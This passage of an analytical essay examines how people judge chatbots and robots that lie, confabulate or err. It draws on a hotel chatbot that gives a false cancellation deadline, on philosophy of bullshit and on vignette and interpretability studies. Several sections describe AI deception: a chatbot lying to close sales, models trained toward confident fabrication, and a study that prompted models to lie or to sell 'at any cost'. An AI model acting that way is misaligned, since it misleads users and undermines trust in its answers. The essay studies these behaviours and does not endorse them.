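# How People Judge Machines That Fabricate, Lie or Make Mistakes

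## Lies, bullshit, errors and admitted uncertainty in machine speech

Chatbots, robots and automated advisers sometimes give people false information. Some people call this a lie and others a glitch, and the choice can affect whom they blame and whether they use the system again. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study these reactions, and interest has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many of their concepts come from older work on human speakers. Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* traces the philosophical debate about lying back at least to Augustine, who wrote on it around 395.

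One false sentence can have very different causes. Suppose a guest is about to book a hotel room and asks the hotel's chatbot how long she can cancel for free. The reply is "until Friday". The real deadline is Thursday. The reply could have come about in at least four ways:

- (a) The chatbot's records list Thursday. Its training favours whatever closes a sale, and "Friday" closes more sales.
- (b) The chatbot has no record of the cancellation terms. "Friday" is simply the kind of date that appears in hotel terms.
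- (c) The chatbot's record lists Friday. The hotel moved the deadline last week and nobody updated the record.
- (d) The chatbot has no record, and the reply adds that it cannot confirm the date.

In the first three cases the guest reads the same words. She can't tell from them whether the cause was a sales trick, an empty database or a stale one, and if she loses her money she may never find out. Researchers often avoid this problem with a vignette study, in which participants read a short story that states what the speaker knew and wanted, and then rate the speaker. The distinctions in those stories were first drawn between human speakers, and some of them fit machines badly.

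### What counts as a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one does not believe with the intention that someone else believe it. No definition is universally accepted.

Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype semantics*, proposed that a typical lie has three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They tested how people use the word with stories covering all eight combinations of these features. According to Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, the speaker's belief that the statement was false best predicted whether people would call it a lie, followed by intent to deceive and then actual falsity. This ranking, which hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English, quotes from Coleman and Kay, came from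 comparing pairs of stories that differed in exactly two features. The dictionary definition that the encyclopedia cites, a false statement made with intent to deceive, therefore requires falsity, the weakest predictor, but omits the speaker's belief, the strongest.

One of the stories shows why falsity matters so little to whether people call a statement a lie. Katerina has not studied for an arithmetic test and tells her mother that she is sick. Her mother takes her temperature, and to Katerina's surprise she really is sick. Kneer reports that 70% of participants called such an accidentally true statement a lie.

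Later researchers disputed this result. Viebahn recounts that Turri and Turri (2015) first got a similar one, with more than 80% of participants saying that the speaker had lied. When they offered a choice between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", 90% picked the second. Wiegmann and colleagues suspected that participants had read this choice as a question about whether the statement was true. They repeated the experiment with options that made clear the statement was true, and a clear majority again called it a lie. On balance, the evidence favours the view that a person can lie by saying something true.

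Whether lying requires an intent to deceive is harder to settle. A witness threatened by a murderer may deny having seen the crime to an investigator who has it on video. Most theorists call this a lie, although the witness cannot hope to fool anyone. Ordinary people also count such bald-faced lies as lies, but Kneer notes that they tend to think the speaker intends to deceive.

It is also possible to deceive without lying. Viebahn gives the case of a doctor whose dying patient asks after her son. The doctor saw the son in good health yesterday and knows that he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie, but "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" is true and would deceive her just as well. A hotel chatbot could deceive a guest in the same way by saying "most of our rooms have free cancellation until Friday" when the guest's room does not.

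The criterion of falsity applies easily to machines, since a chatbot can output a false sentence. Disbelief and intent are harder to apply. Kneer argues that an artificial agent can hold informational states, so it can in some limited sense represent a claim as false even if we don't credit it with rich beliefs. In the sales case, the record listing Thursday serves as that informational state. Philosophers disagree about whether a sales target amounts to an intention, and whether lay people think a robot can lie is a separate, empirical question.

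### Speech without regard for truth

No record contradicts the invented deadline in case (b), and it isn't meant to create a false belief. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005) gave philosophers a term for the human version. Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides an attempt to lead the listener away from what the liar takes to be the facts, while the bullshitter hides that the truth of the statement is of no central interest. A student who has not done the reading and talks confidently in class is bullshitting. *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) opens with Frankfurt's point that lying is impossible for someone who does not think he knows the truth, whereas "Producing bullshit requires no such conviction." Bullshit may therefore happen to be true, as when the student guesses right.

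In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to chatbots. In their abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, they propose that the false statements commonly called AI hallucinations are better understood as bullshit. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit because Frankfurt requires only indifference to truth in some passages, while in others he adds that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Hard bullshit includes an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit does not.

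They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has some, they are directed by its design at producing convincing, humanlike text, and accuracy is a by-product. Either way, it is indifferent to whether its sentences are true. They are more tentative about the hard kind, which depends on treating the program as if it had aims, including the aim of passing for a speaker with beliefs. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* states the least intuitive consequence, that the chatbot is bullshitting even when its statements are true. If the hotel's deadline had really been Friday, the answer in case (b) would have been correct but no better founded.

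The way language models work gives this claim some support. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, explain that developers train a model on vast amounts of text to rank tokens (words or pieces of words) by how likely they are to come next. The chatbot repeats that step to build a reply, sometimes choosing at random among the most likely tokens so that the text varies as human writing does. This works for most prompts, but mistakes are bound to happen where a fact does not fit the broader patterns in the training text. For example, if a hotel connects its chatbot to a booking database that has no entry for cancellation terms, the chatbot can still easily generate a plausible date.

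A later stage of training may make matters worse. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then reward the model for producing the kind these raters prefer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit ignorance, so the model develops a habit of confident fabrication. Scoring rules that reward guessing also encourage this habit. In a transcript from October 2024, a user asks a commercial chatbot for the current time in Tokyo and is told it is 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user points out that the system has no live clock, it apologises and says it should not have given a time. The exchange shows that the system could produce the honest answer but did not give it first. DeVilling offers an argument and a handful of examples, and does not measure how much of the habit comes from the ratings.

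### Whether the word fits a machine

Pantsar and Fabry reject "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" (a clinical term for sincerely filling gaps in memory with invention) as descriptions of what chatbots do. They see all three as metaphors borrowed from the human mind. Such a metaphor fails if the two things compared are too different, if no workable mapping connects them, or if the borrowed idea is unclear.

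"Hallucination" is a poor term for a chatbot's false statements. Scholars disagree about what it covers, but every common definition makes it a conscious perceptual experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have those. Chatbots also produce language, which is closer to action than to perception. "Confabulation" is no better, because in its memory sense it means misremembering a personal past, which a chatbot doesn't have.

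Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe ChatGPT as engaged in a kind of business and define soft bullshit by reference to an agenda. Pantsar and Fabry object that a program does not engage in anything and has no agenda. They also reject the label of hard bullshit. Observers may find it useful to describe a program as if it had intentions, they argue, but that does not give it any. If the intentions really belong to the developers, the subject has changed from a chatbot's mistakes to a company's motives, and Pantsar and Fabry find no evidence that OpenAI built ChatGPT to deceive its users. They prefer words such as "inaccurate" or "wrong". A later version of their paper, in *Synthese*, narrows the criticism to their two main targets, "hallucinating" and "bullshitting".

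The argument against hard bullshit is persuasive, but the one against soft bullshit is less so. Soft bullshit requires little more than the absence of an intention to mislead people about one's agenda, and a thing with no agenda trivially meets that condition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater admit that a rock would meet it too, but a rock does not produce sentences that look like claims about the world.

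The dull vocabulary also has a drawback. "Inaccurate" fits both the invented deadline and the outdated record, but the hotel would have to fix them differently. It can update an outdated record, but if the record is empty, it needs a chatbot that stops when it finds nothing. The word also doesn't apply to an invented date that turns out to be right. "Confident fabrication" keeps the useful part of Frankfurt's distinction, that the claim isn't based on evidence, without implying that the machine has an attitude to truth.

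### Deception defined by its effects

A similar problem arises with "deception", which normally implies intent. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, avoid it by borrowing from biology, where researchers describe animal signals as deceptive without asking what the animal meant. In their definition a system sends a signal *Y* at time *t*, the receiver forms a belief *X*, and the receiver then takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

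- The action brings the system an actual or potential gain, measured by the system's own objectives.
- The action is a rational response to the belief.
- The belief is out of line with the system's own belief, though it need not be false.

In the sales case, the signal is "Friday", the belief is that the guest can still cancel on Friday, the action is the booking, and the gain is the sale.

To exclude ordinary mistakes, Chen and colleagues add tests that an outsider could run. The false signal should become more likely as its payoff rises, and it should recur in similar situations. It should also change what the receiver does, which an experimenter can check by intervening. An investigator at the hotel could compare the answers given to hesitant guests with those given to guests who have already paid. If "Friday" turns up mainly for the hesitant guests, the false date serves a purpose. If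 it turns up at random, it is probably fabrication.

By this standard, a single invented reference is an error, even if it happens to please the user. The behaviour becomes deception once the system consistently exploits false information to gain trust or influence decisions. Chen and colleagues treat the benefits of bullshit as accidental, but they concede that it would have the functional features of deception if indifference to truth reliably produced more engaging answers and those answers led to wider use. DeVilling describes a very similar pattern, in which training rewards a confident manner because people prefer it, but insists that this is *not* deception. They disagree partly because DeVilling's definition depends on the system's relation to truth, while Chen and colleagues' depends on whether the false belief brings a benefit and whether that benefit keeps the behaviour going.

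The functional definition drops intention but still depends on another mental state, belief. Its third condition compares the guest's belief with the system's, so anyone applying the definition has to establish what the system represents as true.

### Stating what the model represents as false

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied the internal workings of language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They found consistent results in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They define the hallucination rate as the probability of a wrong answer when someone simply asks the question. The lying rate is the probability of a wrong answer when the model has an incentive or an instruction to mislead, on questions it otherwise gets right.

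A typical prompt told the model to lie and then asked for the capital of Australia. The researchers read the model's provisional predictions at each layer, or successive stage of computation. Wrong candidates such as Sydney and Melbourne appeared before the reply began, at the formatting markers that separate the user's question from the model's answer. When the researchers disabled certain components at those markers, the model often reverted to the truth. They did not find the same use of the markers in similar tests on truthful answers.

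They then searched for the attention heads that reduced lying the most when switched off. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in a text. They chose questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads brought the lying rate down to the hallucination rate. In one demonstration, the model was told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos and described him as a line cook from New Orleans. Given the same instruction with 20 heads switched off, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

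This is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while it still has the information needed for a correct one, and that this process differs from simply lacking information. The word "lie" is therefore more than a figure of speech in the sales example. But in these tests the intent came from the researchers' prompt, and the results do not show how often a chatbot in ordinary use does this without being told to. Huan and colleagues also gave models goals that only implied lying, such as selling a product at any cost, and found that dishonesty could help a model reach its goal.

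### The four hotel answers compared

The table assumes throughout that the real deadline is Thursday.

| | (a) Sales lie | (b) Invented deadline | (c) Outdated record | (d) Admitted guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date given is false | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot's record | Thursday | None | Friday | None |
| Answer contradicts the record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sales goal drives the false answer | Yes | No | No | No |
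| Answer admits uncertainty | No | No | No | Yes |
| Term | Lie | Confident fabrication | Honest error | Open uncertainty |

The first row is the same in every column, so experimenters have a reason to hold falsity constant and vary the rest. Experimenters who compared a false lie with a true guess could not tell whether people were reacting to the dishonesty or to the wrong date.

Cases (b) and (d) differ only in the chatbot's warning. The warning doesn't make the date any better supported, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater could fairly call both answers soft bullshit. But Frankfurt's bullshitter conceals how little support his claims have, whereas the warning discloses it, so the guest can telephone the front desk before she books.

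A system may also have the information needed for a warning and leave it out. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But if every reply says "the answer is X", the user cannot tell the uncertain answers from the reliable ones. Open uncertainty therefore depends on the wording of the reply as well as on the system's internal confidence estimates.

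### Two kinds of trust

When the guest finds out about the Thursday deadline, she may lose either of two kinds of trust. Performance trust, or competence-based trust, is the expectation that a system can do its task. Moral trust, or integrity-based trust, is the expectation that it is honest and will not act against the user.

The outdated record gives the guest a reason to doubt the chatbot's competence. The sales lie gives her a reason to doubt its honesty but little reason to doubt its competence, since it had the right date all along. The invented deadline is harder to classify. The chatbot failed at the task, but it also presented a guess as a fact, and a guest may well see that as dishonest even though it was not meant to mislead her. The admitted guess is not much use to her either, but it gives her little reason to feel cheated.

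These expectations are based only on the definitions, and people may not separate the cases so neatly. Stated trust also doesn't determine reliance, which means acting on an answer. A guest who says she no longer trusts the chatbot may still book her next room based on what it tells her.

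## Why people condemn human bullshitters less than liars but believe them more

Suppose the hotel replaces its chatbot with a clerk. A clerk who knows that free cancellation ends on Thursday but says "Friday" to get the booking is lying. If the clerk has never looked up the terms and says "Friday" because it sounds about right, that is bullshitting. Psychologists who compare the two mostly use human speakers like these, to find out which speaker people think worse of and which they believe more.

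In the original 1986 version of his essay, Frankfurt observed that people tend to shrug off bullshit but often feel violated by lies, and he left the reason as an exercise for the reader. He also argued that bullshit is a greater threat to the truth than lying, because someone who ignores the facts often enough may lose the habit of checking them. Psychologists combine these claims in the insidious bullshit hypothesis, which holds that people judge bullshit more mildly than lies even though it does more damage to what they believe.

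People could condemn bullshitters less than liars and still ignore everything they say, in which case the leniency would do little harm. Frankfurt was worried about what bullshitting does to the speaker and to public respect for truth, which no laboratory has measured. The experiments measure how much individual listeners believe particular sentences.

### The milder judgment

John Petrocelli, a psychology professor at Wake Forest University, has led much of this research. As Dolan (2026) recounts in *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, his group had already found that people judge bullshitting less harshly than lying. To find out why, the researchers showed 25 college students a pair of scenarios and asked whether bullshitting is as bad as lying, and why. They drew nine possible explanations from the answers and tested them in an experiment. Three helped to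 account statistically for the difference in ratings: ignorance, dishonesty and the expression of an opinion.

Participants probably saw the liar as dishonest and the bullshitter as someone who didn't know better or was only giving an opinion. A guest might forgive the second clerk because he didn't know better. She is less likely to excuse a claim about a cancellation deadline as his opinion, but that excuse fits a lot of everyday bullshit. *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* gives the typical example of a politician who visits a town and declares that its people are what make it wonderful. Few listeners would feel wronged by this, even though he neither knows nor cares whether it is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources) and doesn't mind whether anyone is convinced, as long as they think he is sincere.

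This kind of analysis can't rule out that participants called the liar dishonest because they already thought worse of him.

The role of opinion may reflect a loose standard of honesty. In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues (2025) distinguish honesty as sincerity from honesty as accuracy, mainly in politicians. A man who says what he feels is honest in the sense of being sincere, even if he has his facts wrong. A listener who treats bullshit as opinion is probably judging it by sincerity. This is a mistake with Frankfurt's bullshitter, because he only pretends to care whether he is right.

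People also judge speakers by their intent. In *That's BS! the Effects of Intentions and Consequences on Perceptions of Bullshitters*, Cole, McIlwee and colleagues (2020) ran three vignette studies at DePaul University. Participants rated the warmth, competence and morality of the people in the stories. Two studies compared liars with bullshitters, and the other compared bullshitters who meant harm with those who did not. Liars and malicious bullshitters received the worst ratings. The consequences of what the speaker said had mixed effects.

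If malice alone makes people judge a bullshitter as harshly as a liar, then they are probably lenient toward other bullshitters partly because they assume no harm is meant. To isolate the effect of the speaker's knowing the truth, researchers would have to hold intent constant, for example by comparing a well-meaning bullshitter with someone who tells a kind lie. Cole and colleagues varied malice only among the bullshitters.

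In *Evaluating the social perceptions of bullshit versus lying*, a master's thesis at the University of South Africa, Mtengwana (2025) tested twice whether people judge bullshit more mildly than lying. They did in the first study, of 216 people, but a second study of 190 people did not reproduce the result.

A difference may exist even though Mtengwana's study didn't find one. If half of the 190 participants judged a liar and half judged a bullshitter, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, and a much lower chance of detecting a gap half that size. Still, a large and dependable difference should have appeared in both studies. People probably do judge bullshitters somewhat more mildly on average, but how much more mildly depends on the story, and especially on the motive they read into it.

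### How much belief a bullshitter deserves

The second half of the hypothesis needs more care, because believing a bullshitter more than a liar can be perfectly reasonable.

Say a traveller thinks there is an even chance that the last bus leaves at eleven, and a stranger tells her that it does. How far she should change her mind depends on how likely the stranger was to say so in each case. Let *p* be her starting probability, *a* the chance that the stranger would say "eleven" if it were true, and *b* the chance that he would say it if it were false. Her new probability should be

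*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

A liar who knows the timetable might say "eleven" 10% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Hearing "eleven" from him should lower the traveller's confidence that it is true from 50% to 10%. For a well-informed honest stranger, those figures are reversed, and her confidence should rise to 90%. A pure bullshitter says "eleven" equally often whether or not it is true, so *a* equals *b*, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

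The bullshitter's claim is therefore worthless as evidence, but it still leaves the listener with a higher probability than the liar's claim does. A careful reasoner would rate the bullshitter as more believable than the liar. The listener would be wrong to let his claim raise her probability above 50%, or to grow more confident when he repeats it.

Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran published three experiments in 2026. In the first, according to Dolan, 204 undergraduates used an 11-point scale to rate how likely each of 42 statements was to be true. Half of the statements were true. The researchers attributed the statements to an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter, and defined the last two terms for the students. The students rated the average person's statements most likely to be true and the liar's least likely, with the bullshitter's in between.

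The formula predicts this order, so the result doesn't show that bullshit misled anyone. Half of the statements were true, so participants who gave lower ratings to everything the "liar" said were too suspicious about half the time. An earlier experiment by Petrocelli's group found that bullshit also influenced participants' attitudes towards unfamiliar things more than lies did. This too could be because participants sensibly didn't treat a bullshitter's praise as a sign that the opposite was true.

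A rise in belief without new evidence would be a stronger sign of damage. Petrocelli's group looked for such a rise by letting time pass and by repeating the claims.

### The pizza advertisement and the sleeper effect

People usually discount a message when they learn that it came from an untrustworthy source. Sometimes the message regains influence later, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember the message and the reason to doubt it separately, and the link between them weakens. Weeks later, for example, they recall that a product sounded good but no longer connect this with the untrustworthy source.

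Dolan describes a 2023 study in which Petrocelli and his colleagues had participants read an advertisement for an invented gluten-free pizza, then told them that the advertiser was either a known liar or a known bullshitter. Two weeks later, those who had heard about the bullshitter liked the pizza more than those who had heard about the liar. The researchers also found that people have more "dismissal readiness" for lies, meaning that they find it easier to completely dismiss a known lie than a piece of bullshit.

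A gap after two weeks is not enough to show a sleeper effect, because the gap may have been there from the start. *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2022), a conference abstract on a test of this kind, reports that a warning about bullshit left attitudes closer to the message than a warning about dishonesty did, both immediately and after a delay. If people rate the pizza 4 out of 10 after the liar warning and 5 after the bullshitter warning, and give the same ratings two weeks later, the bullshitter has been more persuasive both times, but there is no sleeper effect. That would require the 5 to rise. Dolan does say that the bullshitter's influence grew over time, and that part of the result counts in favour of the hypothesis.

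In Petrocelli (2021), *Bullshitting and persuasion*, participants read strong or weak arguments that the speaker presented either as based on evidence or as bullshit. The bullshit framing made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less persuasive, so bullshit is not generally good at persuading people. Petrocelli suggests that it leads people to process a message superficially, using cues such as the speaker's attractiveness, while talk of evidence leads them to examine the arguments. Closer examination reveals the flaws of a weak argument and the merits of a strong one, so a casual manner mostly benefits speakers with a poor case. But this study compared bullshit with evidence-based talk, not with lying, so it can't explain the pizza result by itself.

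### Repetition and the late warning

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Across 51 studies from before 2008, the effect was medium-sized, between about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations depending on the comparison. A repeated sentence is easier to process, and readers take the ease as a sign of truth. According to *Judging Truth*, a review of this research, people decide what to believe using feelings such as this ease, base rates (how often claims of this sort turn out to be true), and whatever they can remember about the facts and the source.

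Researchers already knew that a warning given in advance weakens the illusory truth effect. Many experiments on the effect tell participants at the start that some statements will be false. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that the effect is more than twice as large when experimenters leave this warning out, and that the warning still made a difference three to six days later. Petrocelli, Rice and Curran extended this research to bullshitters by varying the speaker's attitude to the truth, as well as when the warning came.

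In their second experiment, as Dolan describes it, 293 students read 66 statements, some of them twice, and rated how interesting they were. One group learned that the author had followed instructions to include some obvious lies. Another learned that the author had followed instructions to include statements made with no regard for the truth, and a control group heard only about false statements. Half of the students got this information before they read anything, and the other half got it just before the last task. In that task, everyone rated the truth of 88 statements, some new and some repeated, on a six-point scale.

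The early warning reduced the illusory truth effect in every group. The late warning led students in the lie and control groups to lower their ratings of the repeated false statements, but students who learned only afterwards that the author was bullshitting, with no regard for the truth, kept rating them as true. Petrocelli told Dolan that this last condition had the strongest effect in the study.

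The students may have corrected more heavily for lies because they assumed that a liar says false things more often than a bullshitter does. The instructions also mentioned "obvious" lies, which might have encouraged students to think they could spot them. The third experiment, with 318 students, addressed the first problem by telling them that exactly half of the statements were false, were lies or were bullshit, depending on their group, and the same pattern appeared.

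This control is good but not perfect, because bullshit can be true by luck, while a lie in such an experiment is false. A careful student who hears that half of the statements are bullshit might reason that some of those are probably true, and so expect fewer than half of all the statements to be false. That would make higher ratings in the bullshit group reasonable. But it would raise the ratings of new and repeated statements alike, so it does not readily explain a larger illusory truth effect, which is the difference between those ratings.

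According to Petrocelli, people flag and reject a liar's claims but don't reject a bullshitter's, because those might be true. Suppose a student half-remembers reading that a certain river is the longest in Europe. If she knows the author was a liar, she can attribute the familiarity to having read a lie and discount it. If she knows the author didn't care whether it was true, the statement could still be true, and its familiarity may be enough to make her believe it. The early warning avoids this because she reads with suspicion from the start.

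Other findings are consistent with this account. In an experiment with 102 people and a week between sessions, repetition made trivia statements seem truer when they were unlabelled, but not when the researchers had marked them as false. Information about a source can also help when it comes late. Misinformation often continues to influence people after a correction, but Ecker, Prike and colleagues found in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* that discrediting its source can reduce that influence. The difficulty seems to be specific to the charge of indifference, which leads people to doubt a claim without giving them grounds to reject it.

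The account still has a gap, because a student told that half of the statements are lies doesn't know which half. She should be about as unsure whether each repeated statement is true as she would be if half were bullshit. Perhaps the word "lie" makes people warier than they should be given the odds. If so, the late warning may have lowered belief in true statements as well as false ones, making the students more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Dolan describes what happened to the repeated falsehoods, but checking this would also require the ratings of repeated true statements.

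Dolan also reports the direction of the differences without their size. Three kinds of source and two warning times make six groups, with roughly 50 students in each if the groups were equal. That is few for comparing the strength of an effect between groups, although each student rated many statements, which makes the measurements more precise. It is reassuring that the pattern appeared twice. The benefit of early warnings is the safer finding, because separate research by Jalbert and colleagues supports it. The failure of late warnings about bullshit comes from one research group working with students, and it should carry less weight until others have repeated it.

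### What carries over to machines

The speakers in these experiments were all human. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that chatbots produce bullshit all the time, which is a reason to apply the findings about bullshitters to chatbots, though some of the findings apply better than others.

The effect of repetition is the easiest to extend to machines. The illusory truth effect depends on how easily a reader processes a sentence, and repetition makes a sentence easier to process whether a person or a program wrote it. A guest who asks the hotel's chatbot for the cancellation deadline twice, and reads "Friday" both times, will probably be more confident in the answer the second time, even though she has no better reason to believe it.

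The comparison between sources is harder to transfer to chatbots. The bullshitter in the bus example had *a* equal to *b*, so his words carried no information. A chatbot's answers usually do carry information, because it learned from text in which true statements are common. On familiar subjects it says true things far more often than false ones, even if Hicks and colleagues are right that nothing in it aims at truth. The traveller would often be right to believe a chatbot about the bus, but its answers are worthless as evidence in cases like the invented deadline. People in these studies are warned about everything the human bullshitter says, while a chatbot's user has to work out which answers to distrust.

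The share of falsehoods was also artificial. Petrocelli, Rice and Curran made half of the statements false so that they could compare the groups. A user whose chatbot is wrong one time in twenty has good reason to believe it most of the time, and may come to rely on it in a way that participants in these experiments could not.

Petrocelli told Dolan that the experiments were also limited to testing labels, since participants read that the author was a liar or a bullshitter but never watched anyone lie or bullshit. He does not think they were reacting to a loaded word, because the result held up when the third experiment defined the terms carefully. But chatbot users often get no description of the system, even after they discover that an answer was wrong. The late-warning result would apply most directly to users who were then told that the system had no regard for the truth. If people react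 to chatbots as the students reacted to an unnamed author, that explanation would correct their beliefs less well than telling them that some of the answers were false, which is roughly what the control group heard.

The milder moral judgment is the least certain to carry over to chatbots, because it depends on what people think the speaker's motives are. Like the second clerk, a chatbot could plausibly be excused for ignorance. Having an opinion doesn't much excuse a made-up date, whoever supplies it. The DePaul result could imply either milder or harsher judgment of a chatbot. A guest who thinks the chatbot is a harmless gadget may forgive it more readily than she would a clerk, but one who suspects that the hotel profits from the wrong date may judge it as participants judged the malicious bullshitters.

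The studies' materials and participants also limit the inference. Petrocelli told Dolan that he wants to move from neutral trivia to political and health claims, where people have reasons to want one answer to be true. The guest has such a reason, because she wants to be able to cancel on Friday, and she also stands to lose money. The wider research on repetition has a similarly narrow base. One systematic search found 181 studies of the illusory truth effect, all from Western universities, and most used whichever participants were easiest to recruit.

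## Whether people think a machine can lie

When the guest learns that free cancellation ended on Thursday, she has to decide what to call the chatbot's answer, such as a lie, a guess or a software fault, before she can decide whom to blame. She can check only one of Coleman and Kay's three features of a typical lie for herself, which is whether the answer was false. To call it a lie, she also has to credit the chatbot with something like knowledge and a purpose.

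Someone might refuse to say that a machine lied about a date because she thinks no machine can lie, whatever its records contain. Or she might accept that a machine could lie but doubt that this one had the right date. Vignette studies mostly test for the first reason, because their stories state what information the machine had. People dealing with real machines have to work that out for themselves.

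### A robot at the reception desk

Kneer ran the most direct vignette test, in which participants read about Ken, a hotel receptionist in London. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to see her one Monday, Ken thinks she is in her office but says that she is not in the hotel. His statement is false in one version and accidentally true in another, where Mary has gone out on errands without his knowledge.

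The two receptionists and two endings made four stories, and each participant read one. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. He analysed the answers of 333, leaving out people who failed a check, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers. Participants answered yes or no to whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest and whether he actually deceived the guest. The percentages below for intent and actual deception are calculated from Kneer's regression coefficients.

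| Share answering yes | Human, false | Robot, false | Human, accidentally true | Robot, accidentally true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

When Ken made the false statement, participants were equally likely to call him a liar whether he was a robot or a human. With roughly 95 people in each group, a true gap of more than about eight percentage points is unlikely. Most participants said that Ken lied even when the guest ended up with a true belief, so they did not think a lie had to succeed. This held for both the robot and the human.

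The results for the accidentally true statement are less clear. The 11-point gap in lie judgments was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read these versions, so the true gap could be between zero and about 25 points. The gap in intent was significant. Kneer thinks it probably explains why somewhat fewer people called the robot a liar than the human, yet he concludes that people ascribe such intentions equally to robots and humans. That is accurate for ordinary false statements, which matter most here, but too strong for the experiment as a whole.

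Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true.

### Knowledge or "knowledge"

People often talk as if machines had minds without believing that they do. A passenger may say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes because that is easier than describing its software. The participants who called the robot a liar could have been talking in the same way.

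*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested this with a story about farming. Jarvis manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence. The story adds either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this". It ends with either a rainy season that dilutes the fertiliser or a dry one in which many people fall ill. Each of the 513 participants read one of the 12 combinations.

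When the story said that Jarvis knew, participants agreed that Jarvis knew, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. They then saw the story again and rated four descriptions on one screen: Jarvis knew about the pollution, Jarvis "knew" about it (in scare quotes), Jarvis had information about it, and Jarvis was aware of it. If people mean it only figuratively when they say a robot knows something, they should prefer the cautious wordings more for the robot than for the human. Stuart and Kneer found no such reliable difference. They conclude that people were unwilling to switch to a metaphorical sense of knowledge when given the chance.

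The result does not fully support that conclusion. Participants did not have to choose between the descriptions, so the same person could agree that the robot "knew" in scare quotes, that it had information, and that it knew, without the scare quotes. They had also just read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so agreeing with it may show only that they had paid attention. Asking them to pick the single best description would have been a stricter test. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that people take back such talk as soon as someone draws attention to it.

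Some results also suggest that people are reluctant to attribute mental states to robots. In the version where Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the human's, although the story said the same thing about both. Stuart and Kneer also cite an earlier study by Banks in which roughly 60% of participants, asked directly, said that a particular robot did not have a mind. But Banks also found that people inferred similar mental states from the same behaviour in a robot and a human. People can evidently attribute knowledge or beliefs to a robot without accepting that it has a mind.

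People's willingness to attribute mental states to a machine may also depend on what the machine is doing. Some will say that a robot receptionist knows where the manager is. But Kneer mentions a study of paintings made by artificial intelligence in which people who accepted a painting as art still denied that the machine had wanted to paint it or believed it was painting.

### What the story gives away

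Kneer's participants read in the story that Ken thought Mary was in her office. The hotel guest sees only the date and is told nothing about beliefs.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the share of people who conclude that the machine had the right information. Let *a* be the share of those people who call its false answer a lie, and *b* the share of everyone else who do. The overall share who see a lie is

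*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

In Kneer's false version *q* is close to 1, so *a* is approximately 92%. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the hotel's guests conclude that the chatbot had the right date, and that a tenth of the others call the answer a lie anyway. About 31% of all guests would then call it a lie, even though they are as ready as Kneer's participants to call a knowing falsehood a lie.

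The same reasoning applies to a human clerk, whose beliefs are also hidden. But *q* may differ between the clerk and the chatbot. A guest who gets a wrong date from software can easily blame a bug or an outdated database, whereas she knows from experience that sales staff sometimes lie. Kneer's matching percentages for the human and the robot therefore don't show that people would accuse them of lying equally often in real life.

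The wording of the question could raise the figure further. Kneer asked whether Ken lied and offered two answers, neither of which was "he malfunctioned". People who would never have thought of the word "lied" themselves may still agree that Ken lied when asked.

Real encounters could also make people more suspicious than a story does. A guest who has lost money and sees that the hotel gained by it has the hotel's possible motive to consider, while Kneer's participants lost nothing. Kneer called for laboratory experiments with deceptive robots to test whether his results hold outside vignettes, though some experiments of roughly this kind already existed.

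### The robot that withheld a prize

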